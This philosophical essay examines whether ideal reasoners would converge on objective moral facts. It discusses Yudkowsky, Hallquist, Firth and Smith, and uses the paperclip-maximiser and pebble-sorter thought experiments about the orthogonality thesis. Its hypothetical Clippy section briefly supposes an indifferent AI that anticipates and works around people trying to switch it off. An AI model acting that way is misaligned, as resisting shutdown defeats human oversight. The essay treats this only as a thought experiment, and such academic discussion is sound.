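# Could a sufficiently sane reasoner discover mind-independent moral facts?

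## The question and the distinctions it needs

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about, whether any of them are true, and how anyone could find out. One long-running dispute is over how far reasoning can take a person towards moral conclusions. Suppose a man torments a dog for amusement. He knows how much it hurts the dog, and he has heard and followed every argument that cruelty is wrong, but he still sees nothing wrong with what he does. Some philosophers would say that he has missed a fact, as someone can look at an X-ray and miss a fracture. Others would say that he has reasoned badly somewhere, even if the mistake is hard to find. Still others would say that he is cruel but may have missed no fact and made no mistake in his reasoning.

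Which of these answers to choose depends partly on what one means by a fact, good reasoning and an argument that ought to have worked. People in this debate use the same words for quite different things, and some of their disagreements, though far from all, disappear once they say what they mean.

### What moral realists claim

Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, divides moral realism into two claims. The first is that people who judge cruelty wrong purport to report a fact and are not just voicing a taste. The second is that there are such facts, so some of these judgements are true. Non-cognitivists reject the first claim. A. J. Ayer held in 1936 that someone who calls stealing wrong states nothing true or false and only expresses disapproval. Error theorists accept the first claim but reject the second. They think no moral judgements are true, roughly as atheists think about claims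 that God exists.

This definition does not require moral facts to be independent of minds. Sayre-McCord's *Moral Realism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005, revised July 2026) treats independence from human thought and practice as a further commitment that only some accounts of realism include. Richard Joyce's *Moral Anti-Realism*, in the same encyclopedia, calls the basic view minimal realism and the view with independence added robust realism. Joyce illustrates the difference with a diamond. It is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but if it is worth $1,000, that depends on what people think it is worth. A robust realist thinks the wrongness of cruelty is independent of people's opinions, as the diamond's composition is.

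Moral facts involve minds in one way. If tormenting a dog is wrong, that is at least partly because the dog suffers, and suffering is mental. If this were enough to make a fact mind-dependent, almost every moral theory would count as anti-realist, including utilitarianism. Robust realists deny that moral facts depend on somebody's verdict. Joyce reports a definition by Elizabeth Tropman (2018) that tries to capture this: a moral fact about an act is objective as long as it does not depend only on what some agent, actual or hypothetical, believes or feels about the act's moral status, or feels about the act itself. Cuneo, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, sets a stricter test. A fact passes if one can give a full metaphysical account of it without mentioning anybody's attitudes, actual or hypothetical.

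Those merely possible attitudes matter a good deal. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that moral properties are dispositions to draw certain reactions from an ideal observer, an imagined judge who is omniscient, disinterested and dispassionate. Firth called his theory objectivist, on the ground that no such observer has to exist. But a mind-independent moral fact, in the sense that the present question requires, is one that would hold whatever any actual or idealised mind believed, wanted or would conclude about it. Firth's facts fail that test. Change how the ideal observer would react and the moral fact changes too. (The philosopher Gideon Rosen doubted in 1994 that anyone could make the notion of objectivity precise enough to argue over. The borderline is certainly untidy, but the carbon and the price still fall on different sides of it.)

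People on internet forums have used "moral realism" in three senses. Some participants mean only that some moral statements are true. In *Debate*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of whether morality is objective, one contributor ties realism to the stronger claim that a person can have reasons to care about something regardless of what they actually care about. The LessWrong post *Implications of Moral Realism on AI Safety* contains a still stronger definition, that a perfectly rational agent would pursue only true goals. This last claim is about what minds will do, and neither of the weaker claims entails it.

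A fact can hold even if nobody accepts it, since everyone could be wrong about the diamond being made of carbon. People can also agree completely where there is no mind-independent fact, as they might about the diamond's price. Joyce argues in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that facts independent of our mental activity are precisely the ones we could all be mistaken about, so the wish for objective moral facts is in tension with the wish for guaranteed access to them. Two common arguments therefore need a further premise about how minds come to know moral facts, which is usually the hardest part to establish. The first is that there is no fact about whether cruelty is wrong, because some rational person would never accept that it is. The second is that if there is such a fact, every rational mind would come to accept it.

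### The claim about minds, written out

The claim that all rational minds would agree is easier to examine as a schema:

*For every mind m in class S, given evidence E and enough reflection, m accepts p.*

The claim that sufficiently sane reasoners would accept "cruelty is wrong" after reflection is too indefinite to assess until someone specifies which reasoners are included, how they reflect and what counts as accepting it.

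The class S might contain every possible mind, every human being, or only minds that reason well. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, a 2013 LessWrong post, argues that some possible minds reject even elementary logic, so no argument in any field persuades all of them. A commenter replied that people who worry about morality have a smaller class in mind, that of every "sufficiently sane/intelligent" mind, and that all of those minds would eventually accept relativity and quantum mechanics. Sanity in this debate means whatever competence in reasoning a view requires before a mind's verdict counts. A single holdout in S refutes the schema, so a wide class makes it very hard to satisfy. Each added requirement for membership in S makes the schema easier to satisfy but less informative about minds at large.

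The question also depends on what process of reflection is meant. One person may be asking whether m accepts p on a first hearing, another whether m would accept it after weighing every argument in the best possible state of mind. The evidence E has to consist of non-moral facts, such as what the dog feels. If the tormentor's "every fact" covered moral facts, the example would assume what is in dispute, because "cruelty is wrong" would either be on his list or not. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no "ought" follows from an "is" without another "ought" among the premises. If he was right, the tormentor can accept everything in E, deduce everything that follows from it, and never reach p. Reflection therefore has to contribute something beyond deduction from E. It might draw on moral judgements that m already makes, adjusting particular judgements and general principles until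 they fit each other, which is one method that Sayre-McCord describes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. But not everything that changes a mind counts as reflection, since a drug could give the tormentor a horror of cruelty without his having reflected at all.

The remaining variable is "accepts", which can mean that m believes cruelty is wrong or that m is moved to avoid it. Motivational internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges a thing good has some motivation, perhaps a weak one, to support it. Their opponents cite people so depressed, weak-willed or evil that they believe an act would secure something valuable but have no motivation to do it. Some realists hold that a person can have a moral belief without being motivated by it, but that such a person is irrational.

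A stock example in the forum debates is Clippy, an imaginary machine whose only aim is to make paperclips. One commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* wrote, "Clippy knows what is moral and what isn't. He just doesn't care." If that description makes sense, the schema could be true of Clippy when it concerns belief and false when it concerns motivation. The two are easy to confuse. The commenter who brought up relativity contrasted it with the lack of any argument that would get a sane paperclip-maker to *value* life, beauty and justice, but this compares believing something about physics with caring about morality. A fairer comparison would be between accepting relativity and coming to believe that destroying life is wrong.

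The numbered argument in *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* at least keeps the steps separate. It opposes the thesis that an agent's intelligence puts very little constraint on its final goals. The author assumes that there are moral facts and that intelligence is causally correlated with having true beliefs, and infers that intelligence is correlated with having true moral beliefs. The author needs another premise, that moral beliefs constrain final goals, to conclude that intelligent agents tend to have moral aims. Anyone who agrees with Clippy's commenter will reject that premise, but can still accept all the earlier steps.

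### Persuading, justifying and committing

A person who asks whether there is a compelling argument against the tormentor could be asking about persuasion. Whether an argument persuades is a psychological matter, and bad arguments often persuade people. A barrister with a fine voice and a poor case may win over a jury, and her argument is compelling in this sense.

An argument can also compel by justifying its conclusion. A smoker who has read the research linking cigarettes to lung cancer has excellent grounds for believing in the link, even if he shrugs and keeps smoking.

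Rational commitment differs from both persuasion and justification. Suppose a manager believes that anyone who arrives late should lose an hour's pay, and she knows that she arrived late on Tuesday. Her own views commit her to docking her own pay. An argument that points this out may not persuade her. It also doesn't justify the conclusion, since her rule may be foolish and she could escape the commitment by dropping it. Commitments that come from a person's attitudes generally last only as long as the attitudes do. A commitment that came from simply being an agent would be harder to escape, which is why some philosophers have looked for one.

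An argument is universally persuasive for a class of minds S if every mind in S would in fact come to accept it on considering it. The tormentor is stipulated to be unpersuaded, so his case counts against any such argument when S includes him. It does not settle whether he has good grounds for thinking cruelty wrong, or whether something else about him already commits him to thinking so.

### Two kinds of irrationality

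The charge that he has reasoned badly is ambiguous in a similar way. Worsnip, in *Immorality and Irrationality*, distinguishes structural rationality (having attitudes that fit together) from substantive rationality (responding correctly to one's reasons). Structural rationality includes having consistent beliefs, intending the means to one's ends and respecting one's own view of what one has reason to do. A woman is structurally irrational if she intends to catch the 7:10 train and believes that she must leave the house by half past six to catch it, but doesn't intend to leave by then. We can see this without knowing whether the trip is a good idea.

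Worsnip illustrates substantive rationality with a diner whose fish contains salmonella. If the diner has no way of knowing this, he is not irrational to eat the fish, even though the salmonella is a decisive reason not to, because rationality requires people to respond only to reasons available to them. Suppose instead that the kitchen shows him a positive laboratory test, and he decides, without any evidence, that the laboratory is lying and the fish is safe. His beliefs may fit together, but he is substantively irrational because he does not respond to the excellent evidence in front of him.

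The tormentor's attitudes may fit together just as well. He wants amusement, he thinks the dog provides it, and he sees no objection. Philippa Foot wrote in 1972 that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". Worsnip agrees that such a man need not be inconsistent, but holds that gross immorality is substantively irrational except in cases of innocent ignorance. The tormentor almost certainly knows that the dog is in pain. The dispute is over whether that pain gives him a reason to stop when he does not care about it. If "sane" means only structurally rational, he seems to qualify for the class S. If it also means substantively rational, whether he qualifies depends on how that dispute is resolved.

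### Five positions

Five views about what reasoning can do in such a case have serious defenders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI writer whose essays prompted much of the LessWrong debate, holds that every argument, in mathematics and science as much as in ethics, would fail to persuade some possible mind. Ideal-observer theorists and many constructivists hold that moral facts are fixed by what suitably idealised reasoners would agree on, so the tormentor is wrong if they would condemn him. Some philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant hold that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to morality, which would make the tormentor inconsistent after all. Robust realists such as Derek Parfit and David Enoch hold that cruelty is wrong regardless of what any reasoner, even an ideal one, would conclude. Philosophers who follow Hume hold that two people can know all the same facts, be perfectly coherent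 and value different things without either being mistaken.

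## The view that no argument persuades every possible mind

Yudkowsky made his case in the blog essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). He was writing about artificial intelligence and wanted to talk people out of the hope that any sufficiently advanced machine would work out the true morality for itself and then live by it. He counts his younger self, as of 1996, among those who held a version of that hope. But his argument applies to minds of every kind, not just artificial ones.

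Yudkowsky thinks the idea of an irresistible argument depends on a mistaken picture of what a mind is. People imagine that a mind contains a core of reasonableness, which overrules the rest of the machinery when it meets a valid argument. They similarly imagine that a computer receives instructions as a servant would and could refuse an unreasonable one. Yudkowsky replies that a computer can review its code only by running more code, so the result depends on the standards its programmers gave it. He says that removing every assumption from a mind would not uncover a neutral judge, but would leave something that can't reason at all, like a rock.

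All minds might still happen to accept some particular argument. Yudkowsky doubts this for two reasons. One comes from counting possible minds, and the other, much better reason comes from thinking about how to rebuild them.

### Counting minds

Yudkowsky considers only minds whose specifications take a trillion bits or less. A trillion bits allow two to the trillionth power specifications, a number with about 300 billion digits. A claim about all of these minds has "two to the trillionth chances to be false", while a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. He infers that for any argument, however convincing it seems to us, at least one possible mind probably rejects it.

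In a 2013 LessWrong thread, a defender of the essay calculated the probability that *N* minds would all accept the same argument. If each mind accepts it with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *N* accept it with probability *pᴺ*. Even if *p* is 0.999999, this is practically zero when *N* has hundreds of billions of digits.

Yudkowsky's reasoning is weak where it assumes that each possible mind is an independent chance for the claim to be false. Another participant asked readers to consider every DNA sequence on Earth that someone could describe in a trillion bits or less. They all contain hydrogen, because hydrogen is part of what DNA is, but Yudkowsky's reasoning would give that claim a vast number of chances to be false. Being a mind could similarly guarantee accepting some argument. If you think there is a one in ten chance that it does, you should think there is at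 least a one in ten chance that every mind accepts the argument, whether there are three minds or two to the trillionth. You can't determine whether one in ten is a sensible estimate by counting the minds.

Some readers also thought that the argument refuted itself. Its premise seems to be that any claim about all minds is very unlikely to be true, but that looks like a claim about all minds, so by its own standard it is very unlikely to be true. This objection fails, as the person who raised it came to agree, because the premise is really that most properties are not shared by every mind. It is also not a problem for Yudkowsky that some possible mind would reject his own argument, since he denies that a good argument has to persuade everybody.

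The repair weakens the argument, though, because a premise about most cases doesn't settle a particular one. Most prime numbers are odd, but that gives us no reason to doubt that 2, which is prime, is even. The statistic is useful for guessing about a prime picked at random, and we know more about 2 than that. People who think they have a universally persuasive argument haven't picked it at random either. They usually think that something about reasoning or agency obliges every mind to accept it. They may be wrong, but the only way to find out is to look at what they say about reasoning or agency. Another participant who defended Yudkowsky conceded that the count shows only that nobody should claim to have such an argument without a good reason.

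### Rebuilding a mind

Yudkowsky's better argument starts from the premise that every belief and decision has to happen in some physical system. If one system hears an argument and accepts it, it should be possible to specify another that obeys the same laws of physics and hears the same argument but doesn't accept it. He imagines a mind in which a certain transistor puts out +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. We could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out and changes the output to −3 volts. For the argument to persuade this mind too, something that nobody built would have to appear from nowhere and stop the man. So whether an argument compels assent is, in Yudkowsky's words, "a property of minds that process arguments".

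This claim doesn't depend on probabilities or an assumption of independence. One holdout is enough to establish it, and Yudkowsky has described how to construct one. In the 2013 discussions someone offered a much simpler example, a program that prints the number 3 whatever anyone types into it, so no argument could get it to print that force-feeding chickens is immoral.

The obvious objection is that the program isn't a mind. In *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?*, a 2013 LessWrong thread, one participant gave the similar example of a computer that prints "2+2=5", and another replied that you can't persuade rocks either. A reader had raised a subtler version of the objection in a 2008 comment on *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. He imagined a copy of his own mind attached to a device that resets it to an earlier state whenever someone asks whether the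 sky is blue. No argument about the sky will ever persuade this combined system. But he would call the copy a mind and the device something outside it, and without the device the copy could be as open to argument as he is.

One could say the same of the grey man. If he only flips one signal, the rest of the mind may still have followed the argument and been convinced by it. A builder who wanted real disbelief would have to change what the mind goes on to infer, expect and do. That must be possible, since those are physical processes too. But the more the builder changes, the easier it is to say that the result no longer reasons. The worry about DNA then returns, because someone might say that a mind has to accept certain arguments to be a mind, just as DNA has to contain hydrogen to be DNA.

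Still, for any argument there can be a physical system that receives it as input and does not accept it, and this system can be as complicated as you like. If all such systems count as minds, Yudkowsky is right that no argument persuades every possible mind, but physics does not settle whether they should count.

But hardly anyone had claimed otherwise. One 2008 commenter called the opposing view a straw man, since we meet irrational minds every day and nobody doubts that they are possible. Another replied that few people would say their arguments ought to convince anyone at all, but that most people argue as if they ought to. That seems fair as a description of how people argue, but it doesn't count against Kant's followers, who say that every agent is committed to morality whether or not the agent accepts it, just as the manager's rule about lateness applies to her even if she refuses to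 dock her own pay.

### Mathematics and science are in the same position

Yudkowsky meant his conclusion to apply to every subject, but many readers thought it was specifically about ethics. Chris Hallquist discovered this in October 2013, in the thread he started about why people had not understood Yudkowsky's essays on metaethics. One commenter mostly agreed that no argument is universally compelling but wished that some were. Hallquist pointed out that Yudkowsky's claim also covered mathematics and science, and asked why it should threaten the objectivity of morality if it did not threaten theirs. The astonished commenter replied that of course those subjects had universally compelling arguments. Hallquist promised to write a post about it.

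The post appeared a few days later. Some of its examples are minds that would strike anyone as mad, such as one that rejects an elementary rule of logic and one that expects the future to be unlike the past. In one of the less exotic examples, Hallquist imagines a believer in a young Earth who gets along well enough in daily life but whom no evidence about the planet's age would ever persuade, however long he lived. No human may actually be like this, but such a mind could certainly exist.

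Hallquist reports that someone had just described having "no universally compelling arguments" cited at them as a decisive refutation of moral realism. Written out, that refutation would go as follows:

*No argument for p persuades every possible mind. Therefore there is no objective fact about whether p.*

Let *p* be the claim that the Earth is billions of years old. The premise is true because no argument would move the creationist, but the conclusion is false because the Earth has an age whatever he thinks. The inference is therefore invalid, and it is still invalid when *p* is the claim that cruelty is wrong. Yudkowsky could accept all of this, since he had concluded that validity and objectivity, wherever they come from, cannot depend on persuading all physically possible minds.

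Hallquist's point removes one reason to think there are no moral facts, but gives no reason to think there are any. Someone could accept it and still believe that geology is about objective facts and ethics is not. For example, the creationist's view of the Earth will lead him to expect the wrong things when he digs up a fossil, whereas the man who torments his dog may correctly predict what the dog will do. In a note added to his post after reading the first comments, Hallquist wondered whether some people who said they were bothered by the lack of universally compelling arguments were really bothered by the orthogonality thesis.

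### Sane minds with other goals

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence can vary independently of its final goals, which are the goals it pursues for their own sake. If the thesis is true, a very intelligent agent could pursue almost any goal, including ones that seem pointless or horrible to us.

The most natural reply to Yudkowsky is that people who believe in universally compelling arguments only mean arguments that would persuade anyone sufficiently sane. That rules out the program that prints 3 as a counterexample, and probably the creationist too. It is not so clear that it rules out a mind that is excellent at finding out facts but wants something different from what we want.

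A participant in the discussion of Hallquist's post described how to make such a mind. Suppose we have a method for predicting the outcomes of actions, and write *M(a)* for the outcome it predicts if the agent takes action *a*. Let *U* be any way of scoring outcomes. The agent takes the available action with the highest *U(M(a))*. (If the method gives only probabilities, the agent can use the average score.) The agent is a paperclip maximiser like Clippy if *U* is the number of paperclips in the world, and something like a devoted vet if *U* is the number of healthy dogs. Both agents have the same *M*, so Clippy knows everything the vet knows about dogs, steel and people.

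Suppose someone now tells Clippy that it is wrong to pull down a hospital for the metal. Clippy can understand the sentence and predict what the speaker will do if it continues. It will stop if stopping leads to more paperclips. It could also rewrite its goal so that it cared about hospitals, but it would score that action like any other, and the score would normally be low because a Clippy that cares about hospitals makes fewer paperclips. Clippy makes no error of understanding or logic, but being told that an act is wrong doesn't in itself change which action it scores highest.

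The recipe may not work for every goal. An agent whose goal was to have no accurate beliefs would soon ruin its own *M*. But this exception is too odd to support the hope that intelligence would bring good aims with it.

A critic in the same discussion objected to calling this agent rational, because we don't usually think people very rational if they ignore good arguments that don't suit them. The reply was that he was confusing two meanings of the word, "effective" and "like a human", and that the recipe needed only effectiveness. That is correct. But if there are good arguments about what to want, an agent built like this will never respond to them, however clever it is, and one might reasonably hesitate to call it sane. The parties disagree about whether such arguments exist, and the recipe doesn't settle the question.

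Another objection, from the 2008 comments, was that the real world restricts which minds there can be. Minds have to achieve things, and if they also live among others and compete for resources, the very intelligent ones might end up differing from each other less than human beings do. That may be true, but it is about which minds are likely to come into existence and last, while Yudkowsky's claim and the orthogonality thesis are about which minds are possible.

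If accepting that cruelty is wrong means being moved to avoid it, and sanity means only being good at prediction and at getting what one wants, then the recipe does show that some sane minds will never accept that cruelty is wrong. A participant in another of the 2013 discussions gave an everyday example. If you do 13 push-ups now, you will have done a prime number of them. You will agree that this is true, but it probably won't motivate you to do them. A warning that drink-driving could kill someone does move most people, because they already care about not killing anyone. An agent that did not care could believe the warning just as firmly and still drive home drunk.

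The recipe's implications for belief are much less clear. *M* is a method for answering questions about causes and effects, and the recipe neither includes nor excludes a method for answering moral questions. One defender of convergence in the 2013 threads said he needed only agreement in belief. He expected rational minds to agree on moral claims, such as the claim that one should maximise the well-being of the group, while still having very different preferences. He could be right, as far as the recipe goes. Clippy might work out that destroying hospitals is wrong without this discovery changing what it wants.

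Or Clippy might never consider the matter. It would need to know what people believe about cruelty, because those beliefs affect what they do, and some of them may try to switch it off. But it could predict what they will do without asking whether their beliefs are true. Its skill at prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that it will find moral facts, even if there are some.

A motivational internalist will say that Clippy can't sincerely judge anything wrong if the judgement doesn't motivate it at all. On this view, Clippy has no moral beliefs of the relevant kind. An internalist who is also a realist then has to say that Clippy is ignorant of some facts, although it may predict events better than anyone who knows them, and that it would remain ignorant of them however much more it learned about causes and effects.

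### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky does not conclude from this that morality is a matter of opinion. He illustrated his own view with a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), about a species that cares above all else about arranging pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The pebble-sorters can't say what makes a heap correct. They are sure that small heaps of 7 and 13 are correct and that 8 would be absurd, but they have trouble with larger heaps. A great leader once declared 91 correct, and educated opinion took centuries to turn against him. Two countries later fought a war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

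The reader can see, though the pebble-sorters can't, that the correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles. The great leader was wrong because 91 is 7 times 13, and the philosopher had a good argument because 1,957 is 19 times 103. The planet's Heap Relativists, who say that opinions about heaps merely drift from one fashion to another, are mistaken because fashion doesn't affect whether 91 is prime.

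The relativists are nearly right, however, when they warn that the intelligent machines the pebble-sorters are about to build may make heaps of 8. Everyone else finds this ridiculous, because they think any powerful intelligence would easily see which heaps were correct. It no doubt would, but it might still have no desire to build them. A comment on the parable makes this point by comparing the machine to the reader, who can also see that a heap of 8 is incorrect but is unlikely to take up sorting pebbles as a result.

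Yudkowsky thinks "right" refers to a particular standard that human beings happen to care about, much as a pebble-sorter's "correct" refers to being prime. On his view, a pebble-sorter who studied us could learn to apply the word "wrong" as accurately as we do, and would agree that tormenting a dog is wrong, but wouldn't care. It would not be disagreeing with us about ethics, just as we don't disagree with it about arithmetic when we leave a heap of 8 alone. Arguments between human beings are different because we have much in common to appeal to, and Yudkowsky allows that some arguments might persuade every neurologically intact human.

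The standard also stays fixed when we imagine people changing. If everyone came to enjoy cruelty, cruelty would still be wrong, because "wrong", as we use it now, would still apply to it. A participant in the 2013 thread on Yudkowsky's metaethics offered this as an explanation of why people who imagine themselves wanting to murder children don't conclude that it would then be all right. (Another reported that their own moral judgements did change when they imagined such things.)

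On this account the wrongness of cruelty is mind-independent in at least one sense, because it does not depend on what anybody thinks of cruelty. Many realists will still find the account incomplete. One early reader of the parable complained that, even if primeness explains everything the pebble-sorters do, there is no reason to go by primeness instead of some other property. A pebble-sorter could make the same complaint about our standard. Yudkowsky can reply that cruelty really is wrong and that this is an excellent reason not to be cruel, but he is then relying on the human standard to defend that same standard, and a pebble-sorter can defend primeness in the same way.

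## The view that moral facts are what ideal reasoners would agree on

The pebble-sorter and the human being each defend a standard by appealing to that same standard. Someone who finds this unsatisfying could ask what they would each approve of if they knew more, imagined things better and had nothing to gain. If everyone under those conditions condemned cruelty, the verdict would no longer be peculiar to humans. Ideal-observer theorists go further and say that an act's wrongness consists in the fact that such judges would condemn it.

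### Firth's ideal observer

For Firth, an act is wrong if every ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with disapproval. If two observers met all his conditions but reacted differently to the same act, it would not be true that the act was wrong, or that it was right.

Firth's ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, so no verdict rests on a factual mistake, such as the belief that dogs feel no pain. Firth leaves out moral facts because including them would make the definition circular. An act would then be wrong if someone who already knew it was wrong disapproved of it.

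Someone can know that a dog is in pain without imagining what the pain is like. Firth therefore gives the ideal observer unlimited imagination as well as knowledge, and calls this imagination omnipercipience. The observer imagines the dog's pain as vividly as the amusement of the person tormenting it.

Two more conditions make the observer impartial. The observer is disinterested, with no stake in particular people or things, which rules out both the tormentor and the dog's devoted owner. The observer is also dispassionate, which rules out a neighbour who is still furious with the dog for biting him. Firth uses these conditions because calling the observer fair or just would bring moral terms back into the definition. He also requires consistency, so that the observer doesn't condemn an act one day and approve of the same act another.

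Finally, the observer is otherwise normal. Without this condition, the observer might not react to anything. A being could know and imagine everything, have no stake in the outcome, and feel nothing about it. Normality supplies the ordinary human tendency to find suffering distressing.

Firth's requirement that the observer be "normal" also accounts for much of the agreement. A normal pebble-sorter with the other five characteristics may still be indifferent to dogs and appalled by a heap of 8. If "normal" means normal for a human being, ideal observers would probably reach the verdict Firth wants on cruelty, but only because of what human beings are like. If it means normal for the observer's own species, there is little reason to expect all ideal observers to reach the same verdict.

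### Smith's argument from reason

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith tried to avoid this reliance on human nature by arguing that reason alone would lead ideal judges to agree, wherever they started.

Smith begins with the link between morality and reasons. As Dalsotto (2018) sets out the argument in *Is convergence in desires possible?*, if it is right to do something in certain circumstances, then anyone in those circumstances has a reason to do it. Smith means a normative reason, one that would justify the act. The tormentor's wish for amusement explains what he does, but that doesn't mean it justifies it.

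Smith then says that what a person has normative reason to do is what he would want himself to do if he were fully rational. The fully rational self is an adviser, not a model to copy. A fully rational version of a recovering alcoholic might be able to sit in a pub all evening without drinking alcohol, but would want his actual self to stay away.

Smith takes most of his account of full rationality from Bernard Williams. The agent must have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly, which includes working out means to ends and imagining the options properly. Smith adds that the agent must be free of conditions such as depression and, above all, must try to make his desires more coherent and unified. *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) gives an example favourable to Smith. Two people want their friends to flourish but don't care about strangers. When they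 try to systematise their desires, they find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, so they come to want everyone to flourish.

None of these conditions specifies what a rational agent must want. As Sobel (1999) points out in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, this is why the argument is interesting. Anyone could guarantee agreement by counting people as rational only if they reached the approved conclusions.

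Smith then claims that there are normative reasons only if all fully rational agents would converge in their desires about what to do in any given circumstances. Otherwise, he thinks, "reason" would mean reason-for-me when I said it and reason-for-you when you said it, so we would be talking past each other. My reasons would also depend on the desires I happened to start with, which he considers arbitrary.

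The agreement has to include every possible agent, not only those who actually exist. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) imagines that everyone who actually exists wants only that there be as much pleasure as possible. They would all agree, but in another possible world everyone might agree on something else, and the moral facts there would be different, so agreement among actual people would still be arbitrary.

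Smith expects convergence mostly because of the history of moral argument. Such argument tends to produce agreement, and he thinks the best explanation is that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but can be known by reflection. People already share words such as "brutal" and "loyal", which requires a good deal of agreement about what to condemn and admire. Argument has helped to end disputes that once looked as hopeless as current ones do, and some of the remaining disputes involve people who have not reasoned about them properly. Smith also explains how argument could change desires as well as beliefs. It would be incoherent to believe that something is desirable and have no desire for it, so as people's beliefs about desirability converge, their desires should too.

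If the expectation is wrong, Smith's premises imply that nobody has a normative reason to do anything. He accepted that an error theory of morality would then be correct.

### Whether reasons require convergence

Sobel thinks there could be reasons even if rational agents didn't converge. Suppose you and I argue about whether Anna has a reason to take a job in Leeds. Even if her reasons depend entirely on her own desires, we are both talking about what she would want if she deliberated properly, and one of us can be wrong. Sobel also doesn't see why a reason can't rest on an arbitrary desire. He could be perfectly rational without preferring chocolate ice cream to vanilla, but his preference still gives him a reason to choose chocolate. On Smith's view, if rational agents turned out not to converge, Sobel wouldn't even have a reason to avoid pain.

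Smith has a good answer to how people with different tastes in ice cream can agree. He treats a person's tastes as part of the circumstances. Someone who prefers vanilla can still want herself to have chocolate in a situation where that is her preference, so she and someone who prefers chocolate agree about what to have in that situation.

Sobel calls this a real strength of the theory, but it doesn't work for everything. Most people who oppose cruelty want not to be cruel even if they come to enjoy cruelty. The philosopher Allan Gibbard calls such commitments ideals, as opposed to tastes. Fully rational agents would have to agree on which of their preferences were tastes and which were ideals, and then on the ideals themselves. Some ideals have little to do with morality. A man might want to be well dressed even after he stops caring how he looks, without thinking that people who don't share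 this ideal are irrational. Full convergence would require him to give up the ideal or everyone else to adopt it.

Smith also argued from moral disagreement to convergence. If one person says that an act is right and another says that it isn't, at most one of them is correct. Rational agents judge truly, so they would converge. Lenman (1999), in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, replies that two people can disagree about whether a gallery should buy a Turner or a Pollock without supposing that reason would eventually settle it. Smith himself expected no convergence about art. He could answer that moral judgements, unlike judgements about art, are true or false in a sense that requires convergence, but he would have to show this, and the fact that people disagree about morality doesn't show it.

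Smith also worried that we couldn't take our moral views seriously if they were rationally optional. Calling someone malignant would then be no better a criticism than saying he comes from Berlin. Lenman thinks the effect of both remarks depends on the hearer's attitudes, and that this need not weaken our commitment to our moral views. Romeo can't show every rational being that it ought to love Juliet, but that doesn't make him love her any less.

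I think the critics are right about reasons in general, but a narrower version of Smith's claim survives.

Sobel grants that if reasons depend on each agent's desires, there are probably no moral reasons that apply to all agents simply because they are rational. Anyone who wants the tormentor to have a moral reason to stop, no matter what he cares about, still needs something like convergence. Smith now says that he moved from a plausible claim about what is morally desirable to a claim about everything desirable.

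### Whether rational agents would converge

Smith's historical evidence that reasoning leads people to moral agreement is weak. Sobel points out that many of the arguments that produced agreement contained mistakes, were aimed at people who couldn't object, or persuaded for reasons other than their merits. Many were also between people who shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary. People who use the word "brutal" already agree about something, but that doesn't show that reasoning made them agree. Smith needs cases in which good arguments and accurate information led people from radically different cultures to agree.

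Religion complicates Smith's appeal to past moral agreement. He agreed with Derek Parfit that belief in God had held back the free development of moral reasoning. But much past moral agreement relied on religious authority, so it can't be good evidence of what free reasoning would achieve. Smith could reply, as he did in the book, that reasoning should improve as religion declines. That may be so, but it is a prediction about future agreement and doesn't make past agreement better evidence.

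Hubin disputes the assumption that correct deliberation can make very different desires converge. He allows that new information can change even what someone wants for its own sake. A man who loves dangerous sports, for example, may lose the desire when he learns how much it frightens his family, but this happens because he also cares about them. One person might want others to flourish, and another might want them to suffer and die, in each case for its own sake. Hubin sees no reason to think these two people's desires would ever converge, even if they had all the facts and as long as they liked to unify their desires. Sharon Street has described other coherent eccentrics of this sort.

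Deliberation might even make people disagree more. Two people with slightly different views about income tax could learn the facts, systematise their desires, and end up as a radical egalitarian and a believer in laissez-faire. Deliberation might also have more than one acceptable outcome for a single person. Hubin calls a set of desires *D′* an admissible successor of *D* if an agent can get from *D* to *D′* by correcting beliefs and deliberating without rational error. If *D* has two admissible successors, there is no single answer to what an agent who starts with *D* would want if fully rational. Hubin thinks it almost certain that some sets of desires have more than one admissible successor, just as more than one theory can fit the same observations.

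Smith's best answer is that deliberation does more than make people's existing desires coherent. People argue about what is desirable, and their desires follow their conclusions. But on his account, saying that something is desirable just means that ideal reasoners would converge on wanting it. The reasoners are therefore trying to work out what they will all end up wanting, with no prior fact about desirability to guide them.

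Dalsotto quotes a 2007 thought experiment by David Enoch. Suppose someone asks people to pick a whole number and they all pick 7. If they are human, perhaps 7 comes naturally to them. If they include every possible person, the result seems miraculous unless there was already something right about 7. But Smith can't say that certain desires were already right. Dalsotto suggests that he add a rational standard for desires, such as Kant's categorical imperative. That might secure agreement, but the standard alone would produce it, so one could define value by the standard without mentioning agreement.

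Lenman uses the Daleks, aliens from the television series *Doctor Who*, as a counterexample to the premise that we can expect rational agents, simply as rational agents, to do what morality requires. Daleks are brilliant at logic and chess, but they care most about conquering territory and exterminating everyone who isn't a Dalek. If rationality means little more than consistency, Daleks are rational. If it means much more, then perhaps only people with a good moral upbringing will count as rational, and the claim that they would agree about morality is not very interesting.

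Smith can fairly reply that being good at chess does not make a Dalek fully rational, and that no Dalek has ever put its desires through the process he describes. But he would have to explain why the process would change those desires, since a desire to exterminate all non-Daleks is already about as general and unified as a desire can be.

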